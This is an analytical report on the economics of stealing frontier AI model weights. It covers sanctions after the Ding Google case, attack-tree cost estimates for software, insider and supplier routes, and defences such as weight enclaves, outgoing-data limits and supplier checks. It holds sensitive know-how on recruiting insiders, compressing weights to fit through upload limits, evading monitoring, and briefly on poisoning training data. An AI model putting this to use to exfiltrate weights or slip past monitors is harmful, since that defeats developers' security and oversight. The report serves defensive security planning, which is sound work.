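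The timing of Ding's uploads helped defeat the espionage charges but didn't prevent the listing, because some of the uploads took place after PAIPA became law and the government only had to decide that Zhisuan had benefited from a theft. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), but the sanctions don't depend on the outcome.

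MiraclePlus, a well-known Chinese venture firm, grew out of an attempt by the American start-up programme Y Combinator to expand into China. Its founder, Lu Qi, was a senior executive at Microsoft and Baidu. The State Department says that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026), MiraclePlus denied having invested, said it had received no warning, and was in talks to have the sanctions lifted. The sanctions took effect while MiraclePlus was still disputing the investment, which prosecutors would have had to prove to a jury.

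All five entities received the same penalties. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, lists an asset freeze and restrictions on large loans, currency exchange, bank transfers and American investment. The government did not add the companies to the Entity List, which might have hurt an AI start-up more by restricting its access to American chips. Anyone doing business with MiraclePlus and its affiliates has until 19 January 2027 to wind it down, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), but Zhisuan's partners got no such period.

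### Making stolen technology harder to fund

Listing MiraclePlus can make Google's files less valuable to the next thief, who may need an investor or a buyer to profit from them, though it doesn't make the files harder to copy. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that prosecutors said Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by replicating and modifying Google's technology. An investor who hears that has good reason to ask how he learned to do it. Failing to ask is risky, because PAIPA's ground for listing supporters doesn't include the word "knowingly".

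Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor is considering putting $2 million into a start-up with suspicious technology. If the government sanctioned the investor, the damage to its whole business would cost it $30 million. A 5 per cent chance of being sanctioned therefore has an expected cost of $1.5 million, or three quarters of the investment. The investor would want at least $1.5 million more in expected profit than it could get from an honest start-up. It would also pay $50,000 for a background check that halved the risk, since the check would cut the expected cost by $750,000.

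The threat works best against a thief like Ding, who needed investors. A founder with enough money doesn't need them, and one who invents a plausible story about where the technology came from may still find them. The ban on American investment also adds less than it seems to, because other rules already restrict it. In a February letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) credited those rules with limiting the flow of American money and expertise into Chinese AI.

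### Threats over distillation

The American government has also threatened sanctions over distillation. China objected to "sanction threats" against its AI companies on 27 July 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). In September, after the American agencies' advisory on distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". CNN quoted him as limiting this to covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft.

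It is unclear where that line is. PAIPA covers only trade secrets as American criminal law defines them, which means the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A developer sells its model's answers to customers, so it may struggle to argue that they are secret. It has a better case for the hidden reasoning behind them. The government could more easily use the Entity List, which requires only a finding that a company's activities are contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests.

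China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. It said that American companies also distil Chinese models, and promised firm countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese AI companies (translated in National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026). By mid-October the United States had not put any of these companies on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The 19 November rule on overseas data centres restricts Chinese companies' access to chips whether or not they have distilled anything.

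China responded to the listing of Zhisuan and MiraclePlus. On 20 October its commerce ministry promised "necessary measures", and on 26 October it published draft rules on foreign theft of Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that the rules would let the ministry bar a foreign company from investing or trading in China, and its staff from entering the country. The ministry could lift the penalties if the company stopped the infringement or paid compensation. The draft was open for comment until 24 November.

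### Why a listing may cost less than expected

Sanctions can have little effect on their targets. In December 2025, China sanctioned American companies and executives involved in arms sales to Taiwan. In *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*, the law firm WilmerHale predicted that the effect would be largely symbolic, because the companies sell little or nothing in China and the executives probably have no assets there. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, called being sanctioned a "Christmas gift". New American sanctions may matter just as little to a Chinese intelligence officer or to a Russian broker that earlier ones have cut off from most Western banks.

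Sanctioned companies can also move business to their subsidiaries. After the United States put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its export blacklist, Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries. One of those subsidiaries was later blacklisted too, and it quickly changed its registered address to a place about two kilometres from its parent, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that the government added 80 organisations to the list in that round, partly to close the gap that subsidiaries had used.

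PAIPA allows the government to list affiliates from the start, as it did with MiraclePlus's funds, but someone has to find them first. Steptoe describes a Russian missile maker that bought equipment from the American company Extreme Networks between 2018 and 2022. Sales to the missile maker were prohibited because a sanctioned company owned most of it, but nine purchase orders falsely named another Russian company as the user. Extreme reported the sales itself and settled with OFAC for $1.53 million.

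Sanctions can provoke retaliation that harms the side imposing them. If China adopts its draft rules, it could use them against an American developer with customers, suppliers or staff in China, so that developer may hesitate to ask its government to list an attacker. China has been cautious so far. WilmerHale notes that China has mostly listed defence companies that don't sell there, and has usually avoided listing parent companies whose other subsidiaries make civilian products China needs.

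Governments also lift sanctions as part of deals with each other. China added 39 names to its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law list in 2025, down from 113 in 2024, and suspended the measures against five after the American and Chinese leaders met in Busan that October. PAIPA's waiver lets the American president make similar deals. A company that expects its government to negotiate for it will plan for a shorter listing and therefore a smaller loss.

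### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

The available cases don't show that cyber sanctions have reduced state hacking. In March 2024 the United States and Britain sanctioned Wuhan XRZ, which The Frontier Post's *Treasury Sanctions China-Linked Hackers for Targeting U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes as a front company that a provincial security department had set up in 2010. Later that year the Treasury itself was hacked, and it then sanctioned a Chinese hacker, Yin Kecheng, over his alleged part in the break-in. In March 2025 it sanctioned Zhou Shuai, a data broker who had allegedly been selling Yin's stolen data since 2018 (UPI's *United States Treasury designates Chinese businessman as hacker* (2025)). It also sanctioned Zhou's company, Shanghai Heiying, which it said had employed many hackers with Chinese state backing.

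Chinese espionage continued, and the number of zero-days that Google linked to Chinese groups doubled in 2025. There might have been even more attacks without sanctions, but this evidence gives an estimator no reason to assume that sanctions had a large effect.

Sanctions have a clearer effect on how the targets do business. If the State Department is right about why Zelenyuk set up his Emirati company, sanctions on Russian banks seem to have made him open a second company without putting him out of business. Operation Zero also cut its top offer for phone exploits, but it did so months before its own listing. MiraclePlus's efforts to get off the list suggest that the penalties worry an investor with a reputation and a portfolio to protect, though they aren't evidence that the penalties have stopped any theft.

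Listings have also been rare. By early November 2026, the government had used PAIPA twice in nearly four years. Both times, the insider had already pleaded guilty or been convicted by a jury. The law requires neither, but in practice a thief who avoids detection also protects the buyer from sanctions.

### A start-up and a state agency

Suppose a venture-funded start-up and a state agency in the same country can each obtain a frontier developer's stolen training code, which would be worth $10 million to either of them. The table shows what a sanctions listing would cost each one. All the figures are invented.

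| Loss | Start-up | State agency |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $20 million, as foreign investors leave and local ones offer worse terms | None |
| Foreign customers | $15 million | None |
| American software and equipment | $10 million to replace | $500,000 to buy through a new front company |
| Legal and administrative costs | $1 million | $500,000 to set up the front company |
| Total | $46 million | $1 million |

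If the start-up and the agency each have a 25 per cent chance of being listed, the expected cost is $11.5 million for the start-up and $250,000 for the agency. The start-up should therefore refuse the code. The agency should take it, because even a certain listing would cost it only a tenth of what it stands to gain.

The code is worth the risk to the start-up if its chance of being listed is below about 22 per cent, and the government's record under PAIPA suggests that the real chance is much lower. Bargaining between governments weakens the threat further. Suppose that half of all listings end early as part of a deal, and that the start-up loses half as much when they do. Its average loss from a listing falls to $34.5 million. At a 25 per cent chance of being listed, its expected cost is then about $8.6 million, which is low enough that it would take the code.

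A hacking contractor's loss would lie between these two, depending on how much of its work comes from its own government. An estimator who has already counted a contractor's lost foreign customers as a cost of indictment shouldn't count them again here.

Sanctions could affect a state more through the companies it wants to help. Suppose the stolen model's lowest value is $167 million, and $67 million of that would come from companies that sell AI services abroad. If those companies refused to run the model for fear of being sanctioned, the most the state would pay for the theft would fall to $100 million. The companies would have reason to fear this only if the developer could show that they were running its model, perhaps with a secret phrase. A state that wanted the model only for its own intelligence service would still pay up to the full $167 million.

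## Combining routes and layers into one estimate

The earlier calculations priced each part of a theft separately: exploits, a recruit, lost tools and punishment. A board or an insurer needs one figure to compare with what the theft is worth to the attacker. That figure depends on which parts an attacker needs together, which can replace each other, and how often an attempt fails.

### Adding along a route and choosing between routes

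The usual method is an attack tree, which *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced to many security specialists. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it show the ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps that the attacker has to complete together. The estimator prices the lowest steps and works upwards, adding the costs where the attacker needs every step and taking the lowest cost where any one step is enough.

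In Schneier's example, an attacker who wants to open a safe could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. In his invented figures, the cheapest way that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them. The last $20,000 of the increase in the bribe therefore adds no protection.

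Defending an expensive route adds nothing to the cost of an attack while a cheaper route stays open. Schneier gives the example of the email encryption program PGP, whose users worried about the length of their encryption keys. An attacker could more easily record what the user typed or tamper with the program, so Schneier compared using longer keys to planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it.

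Adding up costs can overstate the total when one step serves two purposes. Suppose a thief needs control of a Linux server both to read the weights and to hide the copying. If an attack tree lists the $100,000 exploit under each purpose, adding up the branches counts its cost twice. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021), the right calculation depends on whether branches share steps. The paper defines a minimal attack as a set of steps that succeeds but would fail if any step were removed. Listing these sets and pricing each step once per set avoids the double counting.

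### Allowing for failed attempts

A cheap attempt that almost always fails can be an expensive way to steal something. Let *C* be the cost of one attempt in money and staff time, and *p* the chance that it succeeds. Let *d* be the chance that the developer discovers the attempt, and *B* what the attacker then loses in burned access. Finally, let *R* be the expected cost of being named, charged or sanctioned. The expected cost per success, *E*, is:

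E = (C + dB + R) / p

An attacker who can keep trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and pays the sum in brackets each time. If the attacker buys something once and keeps it through every attempt, the estimator should leave its cost out of *C* and add it once at the end.

The formula also works for an attacker who will try only once. If a successful theft is worth *G*, one attempt brings in *pG* on average and costs *C + dB + R*, so it is profitable only if *G* exceeds *E*. The estimator can therefore compare *E* directly with the ceiling price.

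*Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Buldas, Laud and colleagues, 2006) uses this single-attempt version to study a software company whose competitor might steal its code. The example is based on a real company, but with changed numbers. A successful theft was worth $6 million to the competitor. The last column below applies the formula to the paper's figures.

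| Route | Cost of an attempt | Expected penalties | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing a programmer | $1 million | $101,000 | 9% | $12.2 million |
| Network attack | $11,000 | $900 | 0.27% | $4.4 million |
| Robbery | $101,000 | $110,000 | 45% | $470,000 |

The network attack is by far the cheapest to attempt, but its cost per success is more than nine times that of robbery. Buldas and colleagues then found that a $2 million protection package that halved the robber's chance of breaking in made the whole scheme unprofitable, while a $1 million package that doubled the robber's expected penalties left it profitable. Halving *p* doubles the cost per success, while a higher penalty raises only one of the terms in the brackets.

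### When layers fail together

The chance of success is the hardest input to estimate when an attacker has to pass several layers of defence. Suppose each of four layers stops half of all attempts. If the layers fail independently, 6.25 per cent of attempts get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they always fail together, 50 per cent get through. At $5 million an attempt, and ignoring other losses, a success costs $80 million on average in the first case and $10 million in the second.

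Real defences fall somewhere between full dependence and full independence. One simple way to model this is to assume that the layers all hold or all fail in some share of attempts and act independently in the rest.

| Share of attempts in which the layers act as one | Attempts that get through | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | $80 million |
| 10% | 10.6% | $47 million |
| 25% | 17.2% | $29 million |
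| 50% | 28.1% | $18 million |
| All | 50% | $10 million |

A little dependence between layers removes much of their benefit and limits what adding more can achieve. If the layers succeed or fail together in a quarter of attempts, half of those attempts get through regardless of the number of layers, so the cost per success cannot exceed $40 million.

Layers can fail together when they share an administrator, a cloud platform or a supplier. If one person can change the access rules, the approval system and the activity records, an attacker who recruits that person or steals their login defeats all three layers. Peter Williams's position at Trenchant gave him a similar advantage. Someone who controls a cloud platform may also control the separate systems that run on it. If one company provides the firewall, the login system and the monitoring, a break-in at that company could weaken all three.

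Even products from different companies tend to miss the same attacks. Frei (2013), research director of the testing company NSS Labs, found that significantly more exploits got past several products than predicted by models that ignored correlation. The tests covered 37 products from 24 companies and 1,711 exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Layered Security Approach Still Fails to Block Exploits*. Only 19 of the 606 pairs of products stopped every exploit. eWEEK reported that eight exploits got past all nine of the advanced firewalls tested in 2013. If each firewall had independently missed one exploit in five (an assumed rate), the chance of even one exploit getting past all nine would have been below one in 1,000.

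Silicon UK's *Study* reported that a likely cause is security companies' tendency to build their defences from the same threat data. The tests are more than a decade old and covered only products that detect exploits, so they don't give a correlation for an AI developer's defences, but they do make independence a poor default assumption. Frei told eWEEK that layers work well in the right combinations, so an estimator should check which failures any two layers share before multiplying their chances of failure.

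### A full estimate for the hypothetical developer

The hypothetical developer has the software defences assumed earlier, but no two-person approval and no cap on outgoing data. The estimate covers three routes, and its new inputs are invented, like those in the earlier examples.

On the software route, the state needs the same three exploits as before, at $1.4 million for the year. A team of 17 people at $210,000 each adds about $3.6 million, for a total of $5 million. The developer has a 50 per cent chance of discovering the attempt, which would cost the state about $2.3 million in missed opportunities elsewhere. The state has to pass four layers that each stop half of attempts. A quarter of the time, all four stop or miss an attempt together, so 17 per cent of attempts succeed.

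The insider route uses the earlier price of $9.5 million per recruit, which already includes the damage from candidates who report the approach. A recruited insider has a 70 per cent chance of getting the weights out.

The supplier route goes through an outside company that maintains software on the developer's servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for weak attackers, but tampering with hardware as much harder for them. Five people spend six months breaking into the supplier, and eight spend a year working from there towards the weights. The attempt costs $2.4 million, including one Linux exploit kept ready for the year. The state has an 80 per cent chance of getting into the supplier and a 40 per cent chance of reaching the weights from there, or 32 per cent overall. Discovery costs more on this route because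 the supplier's other customers would look for the same intruder. A 50 per cent chance of losing footholds worth $12 million adds $6 million to the expected cost.

The expected cost to the state of being named or having its people charged is $4.1 million on every route, as calculated earlier. Sanctions on a state agency would add only about $250,000, so the table leaves them out.

| | Software | Insider | Supplier |
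|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $5 million | $9.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Expected loss from discovery | $1.2 million | In the price of a recruit | $6 million |
| Expected cost of being named or charged | $4.1 million | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Chance of success | 17% | 70% | 32% |
| Cost per success | $60 million | $19 million | $39 million |
| Range | $18 million to $250 million | $6 million to $42 million | $13 million to $125 million |

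The bottom of the software range assumes that the state makes all its exploits with AI and that the layers always fail together. The top assumes that exploits cost five times what Crowdfense offers and that the layers are fully independent. The bottom of the insider range assumes a volunteer who accepts $1 million and has a 90 per cent chance of success. The top assumes that six in ten candidates report the approach and that a recruit succeeds only 40 per cent of the time. The bottom of the supplier range assumes separate tools, no loss from discovery and a 50 per cent chance of success, and the top assumes a 10 per cent chance.

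The state would choose the insider, so the estimate for this developer is about $19 million, with a range of $6 million to $42 million. A security team that looked only at break-ins would have estimated $60 million.

The software figure also leaves out time. At 17 per cent, the state needs nearly six attempts on average, and each takes up to a year. The four-month lead would be long over by then. The state could run several teams at once, but one discovery might expose them all.

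### Which input matters most

The estimate for the insider route depends most on the chance that a recruit gets the weights out. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the recruit succeeds | 90% to 40% | $15 million to $34 million |
| Payment | $1 million to $10 million | $14 million to $27 million |
| Chance that the state is named | 5% to 50% | $15 million to $28 million |
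| Candidates who accept | One in 5 to one in 20 | $17 million to $25 million |

On the software route, the cost per success depends far more on whether the layers fail together than on the price of exploits. It rises from about $20 million when the layers always fail together to $164 million when they fail independently, but only from $52 million with exploits made with AI to $92 million with the most expensive ones.

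These figures all assume the attacker is a rival state with little to lose from being identified. Schneier stressed that an attack tree is useful only with knowledge of the attacker, since attackers differ in skill, money and willingness to take risks. For the ally in the earlier example, which would lose $1 billion if identified, the insider route would cost about $300 million per success. No estimator could get a figure that high by adjusting the other inputs within their ranges.

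### The result beside the ceiling price and RAND's budgets

By the earlier calculation, the stolen model would be worth $167 million to a state if it arrived three months late and $667 million if the state gained the full four-month lead. The $19 million estimate is about 12 per cent of the lower value and 3 per cent of the higher. Even the top of the range, $42 million, is a quarter of the lower value. A state that wanted to catch up would have good reason to attack this developer. To raise the cost of an attack to $167 million, the developer would have to make the insider route almost nine times as expensive, the supplier route more than four times and the software route nearly three times.

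RAND's budgets limit what an attacker spends on one operation, so the costs compared with them should leave out expected losses and repeated failures. Recruiting one insider costs about $6.5 million in cash: $1 million for ten approaches, $5 million for the payment and $500,000 for handling. One attempt by the software route costs $5 million, and one by the supplier route costs $2.4 million. All three fall between the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 grade and the $10 million budget of OC4. The gap below OC4 is probably wider, because RAND's budget can hardly include salaries at the rate assumed here. The 100 people in an OC4 operation would cost $21 million a year at $210,000 each.

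A state could therefore afford any of the three routes as a standard operation.

### RAND's feasibility scores as a check

RAND's 2024 report also provides a check that does not depend on prices. RAND asked its experts how likely an attacker of each grade was to succeed with each of 38 methods. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives the scores for some of the methods.

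| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to many zero-days at once | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Attacking through services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacking through vendors who hold its information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
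| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching networks with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The 70 per cent chance assumed for the insider falls inside RAND's band for bribery by an OC4 attacker. The 17 per cent for the software route is far below RAND's band for zero-days, but that band is for an attack on an average technology company with SL1 defences, and RAND's experts counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. The 17 per cent is the chance that the whole route succeeds against a better-defended company. Even against RAND's average company, a route with three independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would work only about half the time.

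The bribery estimate is harder to reconcile with RAND's scores. RAND gives OC3 attackers, who have budgets of up to $1 million, a score of 4, while the estimated cash cost is $6.5 million. The gap exists partly because OC3 includes insiders who act on their own and RAND scored the most capable attacker in each grade. RAND's average company also pays its staff less than a frontier AI developer does. But $6.5 million may also be too high, in which case this developer would be even easier to attack.

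RAND's scores are least reliable for suppliers and human recruitment, the two cheapest routes here and the ones the estimate depends on most. Its experts gave very varied answers about both, though they broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They agreed well about digital attacks.

Each score also applies to a single operation. RAND notes that the chance of someone succeeding rises with the number of attempts. A developer whose defences let through 17 per cent of attempts would have about an 85 per cent chance of losing its weights over ten independent attempts, whether they came from one state or ten.

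### How such estimates go wrong

An estimate that treats list prices as the cost of attack is usually easy to spot, because its total changes whenever a broker changes its offers, even when attacking a developer is no easier or harder. Operation Zero's cut in its top offer, for example, did not make any AI developer easier to break into. Such an estimate also tends to leave out the cost of staff and failed attempts. For the hypothetical developer, it would have given $700,000, the price of three exploits on Crowdfense's list, when one attempt costs about $5 million and a success about $60 million.

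Leaving out a route is harder to notice, because the tree looks complete to the people who drew it. Schneier recommended giving the tree to someone else to add what is missing, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He accepted that there is always a chance of forgetting an attack. It is a warning sign if every route in the tree belongs to the department that drew it, or if a test or real break-in follows a path the tree doesn't contain.

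Mixed routes are easy to miss, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real operations usually chain methods from different categories. The earlier example became a mixed route when a stolen login replaced two of the three exploits.

Leaving out a route can only make the estimate too high, and the mistake may stay hidden for years. If the estimator had forgotten the supplier route, the estimate would still have been $19 million. The omission would have affected it only after the developer had made recruitment very expensive. The developer would then have believed that a theft cost $60 million when the true figure was $39 million. RAND thinks it prudent to assume that attackers have methods unknown to the experts it consulted, so any such estimate is better read as an upper limit.

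An estimate is too precise if it has more digits than its inputs, or if a small change in an input reverses the conclusion. Buldas and colleagues calculated that the network attack in their example would earn the competitor $4,289 on average, assuming a 0.6 per cent chance that the company's system contained a flaw the hacker could use. At 0.3 per cent, the competitor would lose about $3,800 on average. They acknowledged that their inputs were expert guesses and argued that order-of-magnitude estimates are often enough, since the estimator mainly needs to know which route is most profitable.

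Jürgenson and Willemson's *Processing Multi-Parameter Attacktrees with Estimated Parameter Values* replaces the single numbers with ranges. An expert might put a cost between 75,600 and 124,000 with 90 per cent confidence. The method turns each range into a bell curve and combines the curves up the tree, so the answer is also a range. Sometimes the combined range includes impossible values, such as a negative cost. The estimator then has to accept a lower level of confidence, which is a useful sign that the inputs are too vague to support the conclusion. The method's ranges for sums are too wide because it adds the standard deviations of independent estimates, even though independent errors partly cancel.

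An estimate that gives the same figure for a new criminal group and a leading intelligence agency does not account for the tools the state already owns. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* makes a similar point about attack trees whose prices assume that the attacker hires people for every task. If the attacker already has the skills, the time each step takes may be a better measure than money.

If the state attacking the hypothetical developer already has the exploits and would pay its staff anyway, its only added costs on the software route are the risk of losing the tools, about $1.5 million an attempt, and the $4.1 million for being named or charged. The cost per success falls from $60 million to about $33 million, although the staff can't attack anyone else in the meantime. Owning tools and employing specialists saves the state much less on the insider route, because the recruit's payment is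 a new expense for every attacker.

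## Choosing defences by the cost they add for the attacker

A defence makes theft more expensive only if it affects the cheapest route, which for the hypothetical developer is recruiting an insider. Faster patching would make the software route more expensive but leave the cost of a theft at about $19 million.

### Raising the cheapest route

A developer can choose its defences by repeating four steps:

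1. Estimate the cost per success of every route.
2. List the defences that affect the cheapest route, with what each costs in money and in researchers' time.
3. Choose the one that adds most to the attacker's cost for what it costs the developer, counting the increase only up to the price of the next cheapest route.
4. Estimate every route again, including any new route that the defence has opened.

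The table applies this to the hypothetical developer, with invented effects. Two-person approval forces the state to recruit two insiders at $9.5 million each. With only 15 people left to approach, it has to offer each recruit $10 million instead of $5 million. Supplier controls halve the chance of success on the supplier route. A limit on outgoing data lengthens the copying to 23 days, and with a 1 per cent chance of discovery each day, only 79 per cent of copies finish.

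| Defence added | Insider | Supplier | Software | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $19 million | $39 million | $60 million | $19 million |
| Two-person approval | $33 million | $39 million | $60 million | $33 million |
| Access cut from 50 people to 15 | $47 million | $39 million | $60 million | $39 million |
| Supplier controls | $47 million | $78 million | $60 million | $47 million |
| Outgoing data limited to 1 megabyte a second | $60 million | $99 million | $75 million | $60 million |

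Supplier controls would have added nothing to the attacker's cost at the start, because the insider route was cheaper. The data limit raises the cost of all three routes by about a quarter, because a thief on any of them has to get the file out. It therefore adds more dollars when the other defences are already in place.

The next table compares what the defences cost the developer each year, again with invented figures.

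| Defence | Money | Researcher hours lost | Attacker cost added | Added per dollar | Added per hour lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | $1 million | 10,000 | $13.6 million | $14 | $1,400 |
| Access cut to 15 people | $500,000 | 20,000 | $6.1 million | $12 | $300 |
| Supplier controls | $3 million | 2,000 | $8.2 million | $3 | $4,100 |
| Data limit | $2 million | 5,000 | $12.4 million | $6 | $2,500 |

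Two-person approval looks best per dollar and supplier controls per hour, so the developer has to put a price on an hour of research to compare them. If its $2 billion a year supports 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours, an hour of research costs $1,000, most of it for computers. At that price, the data limit adds $1.80 to the attacker's cost for each dollar the developer gives up, supplier controls add $1.60, two-person approval adds $1.20, and the cut in access adds only 30 cents.

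These ratios depend on the order in which the defences are added, so the developer should also compare whole packages. Two-person approval and the data limit alone would raise the cost of a theft to about $42 million and cost the developer $18 million a year, including lost time. All four defences would raise it to $60 million and cost the developer $43.5 million a year. $60 million is still only about a third of $167 million, the lowest value calculated for the stolen model.

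### Keeping the weights in fewer places

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, published a first draft of a standard for RAND's highest security level. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes keeping the weights inside "weight enclaves", which are isolated parts of a network that already has no outside connection. Only systems that must read the weights, such as those for training and running the model, would be inside. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the developer had tested and signed. Researchers and their AI systems would run experiments outside the enclaves.

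Keeping the weights in an enclave lowers the attacker's chance of success on several routes. A stolen login on the research network no longer gives access to the weights, and a compromised supplier can reach them only if its software is among the few programs inside the enclave. The enclave has little effect on people who need to work inside it, so the draft adds vetting and two-person rules for them.

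Another defence is hardware that keeps the weights encrypted everywhere outside the AI chip while the model runs, often called confidential computing. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts anything it sends out, so an attacker who has taken over the host computer sees only encrypted data. For the hypothetical developer, control of a Linux server and an escape from a virtual machine would no longer be enough to steal the weights.

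Current chips do not fully provide this. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips the protection depends partly on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Chip makers need years to add such features, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to request them now.

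### Limiting outgoing data

Copying 2 terabytes out of a data centre at 1 megabyte a second takes about 23 days. A limit on that rate built into the hardware holds even if the thief controls every computer behind it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

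A thief can compress the model's weights before uploading them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats this as a serious threat but still recommends strict upload limits. A thief might instead steal a smaller model from the same developer. The table shows how long the theft would take and, in brackets, the chance of finishing undetected if the developer has a 1 per cent chance a day of noticing.

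| File | 1 megabyte a second | 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 2 terabytes | 23 days (79%) | 230 days (10%) |
| Compressed to a quarter, 500 gigabytes | 6 days (94%) | 58 days (56%) |
| Smaller model, 200 gigabytes | 2 days (98%) | 23 days (79%) |

An estimator should therefore base the limit on the smallest version of the model that a thief would accept. If the thief had to copy the full file, the stricter limit would raise the cost of the insider route tenfold, to about $199 million. But this calculation assumes that monitoring has an independent chance of detecting the theft each day. Monitoring that cannot detect the thief's method on the first day may also miss it on every later day. If it cannot detect the method in a quarter of thefts, 32 per cent of copies finish, and the cost rises only threefold.

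The limit also doesn't stop a person from carrying a drive out of the building. Under the SL5 draft, large transfers between enclaves would go on encrypted physical media, and that exception to the limit needs equally strong protection.

The bigger difficulty is the volume of answers sent to customers. Suppose a popular model produces a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each. Its answers come to 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the weights, so a limit loose enough to let them through would also let the weights through in half a day. Compressing the answers would allow a tighter limit, because text compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests reducing the output further by having a weaker model write the full reply and ask the strongest model only very short questions. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its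 answers leave the enclave, but they accept that the method fails if the weights are not much larger than the necessary output.

For these reasons, a tight limit is better suited to an unreleased model that the developer uses for its own research than to one it sells to millions of people. An unreleased model is also the one a state would pay most for.

Monitoring makes the same limit more effective. At 1 megabyte a second, raising the daily chance of discovery from 1 to 5 per cent cuts a thief's chance of finishing a full copy from 79 to 31 per cent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing a message out only if it matches a request that came in, so that a thief inside the data centre needs an accomplice outside to send requests.

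### Checking suppliers

Supplier controls start with a list of every supplier, ranked by how much damage each could do. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that the developer continuously assess every supplier and test a sample of AI chips on delivery, for example to confirm that a chip rejects unsigned code. They also recommend periodically inspecting critical parts, including with X-rays.

Where data travels between sites, they require two encryption devices in a row from different makers. This helps keep the two layers from failing together, because a flaw or hidden entry point in one maker's product does not open the other. The cost to the developer is modest, since only the few devices at the boundary have to come from different makers.

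Training data also comes from outside the developer. Someone could plant text in it that makes the finished model misbehave, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can reliably detect this when the attacker is sophisticated. They propose holding outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it.

### What developers have adopted and what it costs them

Anthropic limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that programs reach the weights only through a narrow, monitored interface. It adds that attackers can recover approximate weights or details of the architecture by querying a model over time, which is a reason to limit customers' queries as well as outgoing data. The first paper reports on Anthropic from outside the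 company and the second makes a recommendation, so an estimator can't learn from either what rate of outgoing data a developer allows or who can change it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and on the present path AI may automate AI research before any developer reaches it.

Developers tighten security gradually, mostly because it slows research. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that these delays burden developers more than the expense of equipment and security staff. When fewer people can access the weights, fewer can contribute to the work, and when teams keep their methods from each other, fewer people notice each other's mistakes. He thinks no company could sustain a measure that halved the pace of research or annoyed researchers so much that they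 left for a competitor. Most measures are far less disruptive than that, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive.

For the hypothetical developer, working 10 per cent more slowly for a year would waste $200 million and lose about five weeks of progress, nearly a third of its four-month lead. A state that stole the weights three months late would gain only one month. Security measures that slowed work this much could therefore shorten the developer's lead by more than the theft would.

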